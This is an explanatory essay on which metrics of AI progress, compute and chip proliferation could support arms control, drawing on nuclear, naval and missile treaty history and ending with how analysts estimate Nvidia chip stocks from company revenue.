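# Metrics of AI Progress, Compute and Proliferation for Arms Control

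## What the metrics are meant to tell arms control planners

Arms control consists of agreements between states, formal or tacit, that limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Such agreements have covered poison gas, battleships, land mines and nuclear missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward subject for arms control because it is closer to electricity than to a weapon, civilian companies build most of it, and a missile with advanced guidance software can look exactly like one without it. A government that wants to limit some military use of AI must first find out who has which capabilities, which is largely a measurement problem.

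*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with metrics of AI's progress and its proliferation, meaning its spread to more states or groups. These would help show where arms control is possible and what challenges are coming. Lamberth and Scharre repeated the advice almost unchanged in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2023. Neither version names a metric. Both cite two sources in a single endnote: the AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical survey of the field, and Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which was written for governments in general, mostly with domestic regulation in mind.

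The recommendation does not specify which metrics to track, and the candidates differ greatly. Research papers are easy to count but reveal little about armies. Even a good count of chips, which is hard to get, shows who could build a large AI system but little about what it would be for. Which metrics a planner needs depends on why arms control succeeds, which Lamberth and Scharre discuss at length.

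### Why arms control succeeds, and what one would want to know

Their account draws on cases from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and it condenses longer lists of criteria by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, into two factors that determine whether arms control succeeds, desirability and feasibility. To judge desirability, a state weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning the suffering it causes, its failure to spare civilians, or its tendency to upset the political or military order. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible.

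The feasibility of an arms control agreement depends on four factors. States need to know clearly what the agreement forbids. They need to be able to comply, which is harder when a stray bomber or a careless commander can break the rule by accident. They need some way to verify whether the other parties are complying. The agreement also has a better chance if it needs the consent of fewer states.

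An indicator is a quantity that someone tracks over time because it may reveal something they cannot observe directly. Although Lamberth and Scharre do not do so, one can ask what an indicator would have to reveal about each of these factors.

| Factor | Question for an indicator | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | How much does AI improve this weapon or task, and how many forces already rely on it? | Tests of AI models; purchases and battlefield use |
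| Perceived horribleness | Does the system harm civilians or escalate a crisis more often than what it replaces? | Incident records; trials |
| Clarity | Is there a measurable line between the permitted and the forbidden? | Weight, range, chip performance, size of a training run |
| Ability to comply | How many firms and units inside one state could cross the line without its government's consent? | Ownership of chips and models |
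| Ability to verify | Would other states notice a breach before it changed the military balance? | Satellite images, trade records, construction times |
| Number of states needed | How many states could build this now, and how many in three years? | Chip holdings, training costs, speed of imitation |

The bottom row suits measurement best because "How many states could build this?" has a numerical answer, even if nobody knows it exactly. That number directly affects how many delegations have to take part in negotiations.

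A weapon's horribleness is nearly impossible to quantify. States agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently although, as CNAS remarks, it is not obvious why being blinded is worse for a soldier than being killed. Statistics on wounds would not have predicted that treaty. Indicators can, however, supply facts for campaigners and generals to argue about.

Many armed forces regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, but Lamberth and Scharre suspect that this rhetoric exceeds what those forces invest. A record of what they buy and use would help show whether the rhetoric overstates or understates AI's military value. It would also help planners decide when to seek limits, because governments find it easier to renounce a weapon that their forces do not yet depend on. A rise in fielded systems may mean that the opportunity is closing.

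Verification is the factor on which AI looks worst. Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways to deal with software that outsiders cannot see. Inspectors could examine the code, but a state could load different code after they left. States could agree on how systems must behave, such as how far an unmanned ship keeps from other vessels, but an update could quickly change that behaviour too. They could limit observable physical features instead of intelligence, for instance by banning all small armed drones when the real concern is the intelligent ones. Or they could restrict the computing hardware on which AI depends. The last two options have an advantage because hardware takes longer to change than code, and this difference explains much of the interest in AI metrics.

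### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or label an image. AI chips are processors designed mainly for these two tasks. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance.

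Suppose a state owns 20,000 older chips, each half as fast as an H100. That makes 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so let them average 40 percent of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the stock then delivers

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

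Suppose an agreement sets a compute threshold above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a ban. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the state crosses it after about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would need most of a year. Planners can therefore use a count of chips to estimate, before any model exists, the soonest anyone could cross the threshold.

The capability that developers can reach under a fixed compute threshold grows over time, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If the same rate held for the imaginary model above, an equally capable model eighteen months later would take a quarter of the compute, about 0.8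 × 10^25 FLOP, and would fall below the threshold. Other abilities may not follow the ImageNet rate, but any fixed threshold has this problem to some degree.

Hardware also matters much less once a model exists. Using a model once takes far less compute than training it, which is why Lamberth and Scharre consider training the best stage to control. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives people the result of a training run they could never have paid for. Theft or a leak has the same effect. Chip counts therefore help planners judge who can make the most advanced models, but they are rather poor evidence of who can use last year's.

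### Measuring once and measuring continually

The paper in Lamberth and Scharre's endnote, by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, is more specific about what to collect. It begins by criticizing how governments learn about AI. They use inflation figures to steer economies and traffic data to plan roads, but for AI they convene some experts, which is slow and haphazard.

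Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to reveal changes. In their example, the Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition systems in 2018 and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. This was a single audit, and the vendors could update their products the week after. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. The distinction applies readily to arms control. A one-time survey might establish that four states can build some system, but the number could rise to nine while negotiators spend three years on a four-party treaty.

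They proposed that governments track several things that matter here:

- research activity and progress, through counts of publications and through scores on benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare systems;
- technical maturity in particular fields, including security-relevant ones such as following a pedestrian from camera to camera, identifying a speaker by voice, or attacking and defending software without human help;
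- the share of key inputs that each actor controls, which they list as talent, data, computational resources and the means to produce those resources.

The shares of inputs come closest to what an arms control planner needs. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to identify which actors a government would have to regulate. Planners similarly need to know which states would have to sign an agreement. Whittlestone and Clark also saw value in comparing trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, a government would want to know, even if neither trend looked alarming alone.

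Two features of the proposal limit what it can do for arms control. Whittlestone and Clark expected to rely mostly on public material, such as open papers, open code and products that any customer can buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. They did allow that some security monitoring would draw on classified data. Open sources work tolerably well while researchers want to publish. But a state with something to hide can tell its laboratories to stop publishing, and a fall in publications might then mean either that a programme had ended or that it had become serious.

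Some abilities are also hard to test. Whittlestone and Clark single out robotics, where test environments vary, hardware breaks and experiments are expensive. Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick and stow items on shelves from 2015 to 2017. Whittlestone and Clark understand that the company dropped it because progress had been disappointing. This gap in testing matters for arms control because many of the weapons that people want to limit are robots.

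### Why more transparency is not always better

Better information does not always help arms control. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that states fear secret cheating, and more information reduces that fear. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could dispel the fear at any time by letting inspectors in. States mostly refuse because inspectors would see more than whether the state is cheating.

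Their model has two states. One may arm in secret, the other watches. Suppose the watching state relies on what it can gather without help: spies, intercepted communications, and satellites and other sensors. (Treaties call a state's own technical collection "national technical means".) An agreement without inspections can then hold only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k .$$

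The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Success brings the cheater a position worth *W*, compared with *V* if the agreement collapses. On the left, *S* is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if arming succeeds, because success reveals the weapon. If arming fails, the cheater loses the reward only if the watching state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

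τ therefore has a floor. The faster a state could arm, and the more it would gain by arming, the better the monitoring has to be. If unaided monitoring falls below the floor, the arming state can raise τ by allowing inspections. But inspections also give the watching state useful military information, and past some point that state gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. So τ also has a ceiling, and an agreement with inspections is possible only where the floor is below the ceiling. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons, the interwar conferences and the Cold War.

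The model implies that the accuracy a metric needs depends on the limit being verified. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a state with advanced nuclear skills to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, since a few hidden warheads matter much less in the first case. By the same reasoning, estimates too rough to verify a total ban on AI chips could be accurate enough for a high ceiling.

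The location of the chips also affects how much an inspection exposes. Inspecting a commercial data centre in a country with a free press reveals less of military value than inspecting one inside a defence ministry, although the commercial one may hold trade secrets that its owner guards just as closely. Evidence that outsiders can collect without permission is therefore particularly valuable, because the observed state does not have to give inspectors access.

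Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms, which matter for AI because estimates of chips or training runs can be too high or too low. In the model, the monitoring side may miss a violation but never detects one that didn't happen. A false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, so a real monitoring system has to limit both false alarms and missed violations, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

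Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They classified 24 of them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. An agreement needs more monitoring when the uses are hard to tell apart. Monitoring is more dangerous when the technology is widely embedded, because inspectors see more than they came to inspect. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies with both problems, which the paper places in a "dead zone".

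As Lamberth and Scharre describe it, AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone because it is everywhere and outsiders cannot see what the software does. But arms control does not have to cover all of AI. A warehouse full of AI chips is large and stays in one place, and Vaynman and Volpe list physical size among the features that make a technology easier to identify. The warehouse still looks much the same whether the chips are training a translation model or planning air strikes. Hardware metrics therefore make the activity easier to observe but leave its purpose unclear.

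### How accurate is accurate enough

A planner might want an indicator for early warning, for deciding whether to negotiate, or for verifying an agreement in force. The same number can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. For example, if outside analysts estimate a country's stock at 90,000 H100-equivalents, and that estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the true figure lies between 60,000 and 135,000.

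An estimate this rough is enough for early warning. It shows that the country has tens of thousands of chips rather than a few hundred, and if the same method gave 30,000 last year, it also shows that the number is changing. Warning depends far more on the direction and speed of change, and on a consistent method, than on precision. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute behind leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, or every ten months for the very largest. At those rates, an error of a factor of two shifts a forecast by six to ten months, which is inconvenient but tolerable. They also put the total growth over the period at ten billionfold, but doubling every six months for twelve years gives about 17 millionfold, so the two figures cannot describe the same series. The discrepancy would matter to a treaty inspector but not to a planner watching for a trend.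 False alarms also do little harm at this stage, since the usual response is to investigate further.

To decide whether to negotiate, planners need to know how many states have the capability, how far the leaders are ahead of the rest, how quickly a state could gain by breaking a limit, and whether anyone would notice in time. An error matters if it changes one of those answers. Mistaking 90,000 chips for 130,000 probably would not, but missing a third country with a comparable stock could make the negotiation fail before it started.

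Planners also need political information that counts of chips or papers cannot provide. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can open the way to agreements between adversaries by making each less certain of the other. A planner with excellent metrics but no political intelligence could miss such an opportunity.

Verification is much more demanding. If the agreement caps each party at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate of 90,000 cannot show whether the country is complying, because the true figure may be well under the limit or a third over it. Either the estimate has to improve, or the parties have to set the limit so that only a violation far larger than the error would matter militarily. The evidence must also show which party committed the violation, and it must arrive before that party has benefited.

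Incentives change once a limit exists. Before an agreement, a company may announce its new data centre to impress investors. Afterwards, a government that intends to cheat has reason to stop the announcement, split the site into smaller ones, or buy through intermediaries. An error rate that analysts estimated before anyone began concealing compute is likely to be too low afterwards.

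## What earlier arms control shows about choosing what to count

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States, creating a "missile gap". The intelligence agencies that overestimated the Soviet force were estimating a closed industry's output from outside, and anyone estimating another country's AI capacity today is in much the same position.

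### The missile gap

Soviet security hid nearly all of the missile industry, so American analysts had to infer the size of the force. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified history from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes how they switched from counting missiles to counting launchers in an estimate that the agencies adopted in February 1960. Launchers were a better unit. A footnote in the State Department's text of the next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* (August 1960), explains that a count of launchers also captures the guidance, fuelling, testing and housing facilities that a working missile needs.

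The analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. When they made the projection, nobody had identified an operational launcher outside the test range. They based the low end on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two, with no direct evidence of how fast any factory was producing.

The agencies correctly observed that the Soviets kept test-firing the SS-6, their first ICBM. Part of the error came from taking these tests as strong evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was reliable but huge, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to field very few and wait for a smaller successor.

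The agencies also struggled to weigh evidence that missiles were absent. Early in 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four others as possible. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the United States had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. In another footnote to the August estimate, Army intelligence objected that its colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed "negative indications" as insufficient. The Army was right, although the projection it preferred was still about twice the eventual figure.

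Better evidence arrived within a year. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, returned usable film in August 1960, and its pictures from the summer of 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile told them that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table shows their successive projections for mid-1963.

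| Date of the estimate | Main or CIA projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 launchers | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number, mid-1963 | 91 | |

The actual number comes from Parkinson and Potter. It is consistent with a later American estimate of 105 to 120 operational launchers that October, which appears in the State Department's published records.

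The new evidence lowered some estimates but not all. The September estimate kept the count of medium-range launchers, which threatened Europe, at 250 to 300, but the agencies were now more confident in it and had learned that most of these missiles were at fixed sites. The estimates improved because the agencies were counting objects on the ground, after years of inferring the numbers from assumptions about factories and Soviet intentions.

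Interests also affected the numbers. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, notes that the Air Force benefited from a large Soviet threat and consistently projected the most missiles, though he does not claim to know its motives. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages because he wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power. Thielmann also blames the tendency to confuse what the Soviets could build with what they probably would build. People could easily make the same mistake with a count of AI chips, by confusing what a country could do with them with what it probably will do.

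### Warships and launchers designed to the limit

Once a treaty limits a quantity, engineers start designing to the limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

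Tonnage was a sensible unit for battleships. Guns, armour and engines are heavy, so weight tracked fighting power fairly well, and a ship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Its drafters carefully defined the unit, "standard displacement", as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

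Navies designed ships to exploit these definitions. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies promptly began building them to the maximum size. An aircraft carrier under 10,000 tons did not legally count as a carrier, so Japan planned one, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that loophole but opened another by classifying cruisers by the size of their guns. Japan gave its *Mogami* class fifteen 6.1-inch guns on mountings that could later take 8-inch ones, and swapped the guns after leaving the treaty system. Some navies also lied about tonnage. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, officially 10,000 tons, were more than 1,000 tons overweight.

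The treaty still halted a battleship race, but its tonnage figures were less informative about the next war, in which carrier aircraft did much of what the diplomats had expected battleships to do.

Fifty years later the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced an interim agreement that froze launchers. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Tubes on submarines could rise to 710 and 950. By 1972 satellites could count silos and submarines reliably, so the agreement avoided the problem that had produced the missile gap. It placed no limit on how many warheads one missile could carry, however, and the United States had already begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Its 550 Minuteman III missiles came to carry three each. Its 496 Poseidon missiles carried about ten each:

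$$550\times 3 + 496\times 10 = 6{,}610\ \text{warheads on}\ 1{,}046\ \text{launchers.}$$

With one warhead per missile, the same launchers would have held 1,046. The Soviets followed, eventually putting up to ten warheads on their largest missile. Everyone could verify the number in the agreement, but it became a worse measure of the threat every year.

The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have partly fixed the launcher limit. If a state had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty would have counted every launcher of that missile as a multiple-warhead launcher. The rule relied on flight tests because outsiders could observe them without having to look under each missile's nose cone, which they could not do. Rising algorithmic efficiency weakens a fixed compute threshold much as multiple warheads weakened the launcher limit.

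### Test yields and geology

The yield dispute turned on an error that better instruments alone would not have removed. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side judged the other's tests mainly from seismic waves, using a relation of the form

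$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y,$$

where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. American analysts could fit the constants *a* and *b* to their own tests in Nevada, whose yields they knew. But the mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic energy, whereas the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits it well.

Seismologists' later fits give roughly *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, against 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at exactly the treaty limit of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

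American analysts knew of the problem and applied corrections, but they disagreed about how large the corrections should be. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had likely violated the threshold, a finding that many seismologists disputed. Because the error was a bias, measuring more explosions with the wrong constants would have made the estimates look more precise without making them more accurate. Calibration helped. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its own test site with a cable that sensed the shock wave near the bomb. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a protocol that provided for such measurements. AI analysts could make a similar mistake by tuning a method on companies that publish their figures and then applying it to a laboratory that does not.

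### Three inspections or seven

The limits of seismology had already complicated negotiations for a complete test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. No seismologist had derived either figure, and each reflected a government's judgment of how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence publication *War on the Rocks*, uses the episode to show how technical doubt can lead governments to negotiate over a number chosen on political grounds.

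A made-up example shows why the science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is an illegal test, three inspections have a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven have a 14 percent chance. If ten are illegal tests, the chance of finding at least one is about 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. Someone who fears a single secret test would consider even seven inspections far too few, while someone who thinks only a long series of tests would matter may accept three.

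The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, so the number alone did not cause the talks to fail. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold. He gives three warnings. The first, which Coe and Vaynman also make about inspections, is that monitoring data will contain secrets as well as evidence of compliance. To find out how large a run was, a monitor may have to learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are. The second is that AI makes this problem worse. Better analysis can combine harmless-looking records with power use, hiring and satellite images, and a state has to consider what future systems might extract from records its rival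 has stored. The third, which he takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that governments decide politically what counts as adequate verification. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

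According to Daley, these problems make one another worse. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access. His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for engineers to design monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what the monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a determined state.

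Daley argues for the loop without measuring it, and the yield dispute is a partial counterexample, since the two sides admitted each other's instruments, the uncertainty shrank, and the treaty came into force. But this took sixteen years from signature, and relations between the superpowers had improved greatly by then. Daley wants joint technical testing to begin before governments harden their positions. He also wants its cycles to be much shorter than the two decades an international group of experts spent preparing the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban. His scheme also depends on neither country expecting a small lead in AI to become permanent, because a country that expected this would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

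### A unit tied to the bomb

Nuclear inspectors count in "significant quantities", a kind of unit that most other arms controllers lack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture.

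The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.

With such a unit, inspectors can say how accurate a measurement has to be. Suppose they want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium and will accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they need

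$$(1.64+1.28)\,\sigma \le 8\ \text{kg},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma \le 2.7\ \text{kg}.$$

A large commercial reprocessing plant can handle about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error there is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone therefore cannot meet the goal, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Critics think the significant quantity is set too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but they can at least base their argument on how much plutonium a bomb needs.

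An equivalent for AI would be the amount of compute sufficient to produce a specified military ability, with the goal of detecting a training run before it finishes. Negotiators would need to revise the compute figure regularly because it isn't fixed by anything comparable to the physics of plutonium, which keeps the nuclear figure within fairly narrow limits. If one side considered a revision urgent, the other could see it as an attempt to renegotiate the agreement.

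### Technologies that resist counting

Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain why inspectors could enter nuclear plants, why naval arms control worked without inspectors, and why other technologies went uncontrolled. In their account, how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use depends on what a technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, where and how states deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. A battleship carries armour and heavy guns that no freighter has, whereas a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

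Cheap technologies with many uses become the most widely embedded and are the riskiest to open to inspectors. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones also sees how the country builds its other drones, including commercial ones. Nuclear plants are comparatively isolated, so a visit reveals little about the rest of the country's military.

| | Few, separate uses | Embedded in armed forces or the economy |
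|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

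The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the bottom right-hand corner, and it has no standing system of verification.

A technology can move between these cells. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because Soviet space rockets and ICBMs used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s ICBMs sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on well-known open pads, and the Americans no longer asked for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons once spacecraft could dock with one another, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Negotiations on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989.

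Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to remain both indistinguishable and embedded, the worst combination for arms control. They think states would do better to regulate behaviour, though that means responding only after the damage is done. Their evidence applies less directly to hardware, because they studied complete weapons and platforms and deliberately excluded components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would also count as indistinguishable and embedded, and that no agreements limit them, but they attribute the lack of agreements partly to states having had little to gain from restraint. Their cases therefore don't show whether states could agree to limit a component when they did have something to gain.

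### A test for indicators, and the software objection

The cases suggest four questions to ask of any proposed indicator:

- Can outsiders observe it, preferably without the observed state's help?
- Does it change slowly enough for them to notice and respond?
- Does a given amount correspond to a reasonably stable military gain?
- Would it cost a state a lot to keep the number down while keeping the capability?

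Battleship tonnage had all but the last of these features. The launchers counted under SALT I were visible and slow to build, but the parties could gain a great deal of destructive power without adding any launchers. Plutonium has the most stable connection to military value, but outsiders can hardly measure it unless the state lets them in. The features often conflict because what matters most about a weapon tends to be inside it, where outsiders have difficulty measuring it.

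By this test, training compute is a reasonably good indicator for now. Daley calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event", since it takes chips, power and coordination. The link between training compute and capability is weaker, and he warns that compute is not a permanent proxy. Some models become more capable by using extra computation while answering, without a new training run. A state could also split a run among several firms or countries, so an agreement would need rules for adding up the compute used in each part.

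A more basic objection is that software has nothing like a hull or a silo to count. Rand (2023), in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, points out that many advances in computing involve no physical object that anyone could track. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support the objection by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, whose verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, a missile that by their account looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but no accepted instrument can make a comparable measurement of a neural network.

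The usual reply is that treaties have often limited a visible proxy for the real concern. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War agreements restricted whole classes of missiles, although the main concern was the nuclear warheads on them, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. The neutron detector supports this reply as much as the objection, because inspectors only needed it to identify the missile in front of them and did not have to examine how the warhead worked. An AI agreement could likewise limit chips and data centres, which are visible, even if the models remained opaque.

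Limiting a proxy also restricts things that are not the target. The 1987 treaty banned both countries' conventional ground-launched missiles in the prohibited ranges as well as their nuclear ones, and a limit on large data centres would affect much civilian business. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way that supports the objectors. A nuclear warhead still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it, whereas a finished model no longer needs the cluster that trained it. Timing therefore matters more for AI than it did for silos. If monitors discover a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have, in Daley's terms, information but no warning.

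## Counting AI chips from production, sales and trade records

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip, so outsiders may be able to count the finished ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to verify AI agreements. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins the logic to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now.

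This concentration also lets analysts check a count made from sales. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates how many wafers and how much packaging and memory the suppliers produce, then compares these amounts with what its estimated number of chips would have needed. If the chips would have needed more packaging than suppliers produced, the count is too high. A count that is too low is harder to catch, because some of the components go into other products.

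### From company accounts to a stock of chips

Most public estimates lean on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database whose largest part covers Nvidia, the biggest seller. The method begins with revenue. In the fiscal year to January 2025 Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products, of which Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 percent as hardware. The next step is to split the money between chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors. About 80 percent came from the Hopper generation, meaning the H100 and its successor the H200. For the average price of a Hopper in 2024 Epoch uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000. Most reports put the H100 in the low to mid $20,000s, but Epoch adjusted upwards because some of the revenue may come from whole servers, and to fit Nvidia's own disclosure of its sales. A rough version of the calculation, with a mid-range price, is

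$$\frac{\$102.3\ \text{billion}\times 0.97\times 0.80}{\$28{,}200}\approx 2.8\ \text{million chips}.$$

The low price would give 3.2 million and the high price 2.5 million. Epoch's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for 2024.

A disclosure by Nvidia provides a partial check on Epoch's model. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells, the next generation, outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few. That is quite accurate for an outside estimate, but the Hopper figure is not an independent test because Epoch took Huang's total into account when it set its price assumptions. Nvidia is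 also a listed American company with strong reasons to tell investors how much it sells.

Analysts then work out who bought the chips. Nvidia discloses that roughly half its data-centre revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks those shares against the companies' capital spending, and adds 3 to 6 percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts because big customers get discounts. It estimates the number of chips at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from the capacity of xAI's data centres. The cloud company CoreWeave is easier to assess because it has published its number of processors and its power capacity. For China, Epoch counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, plus Huawei's output.

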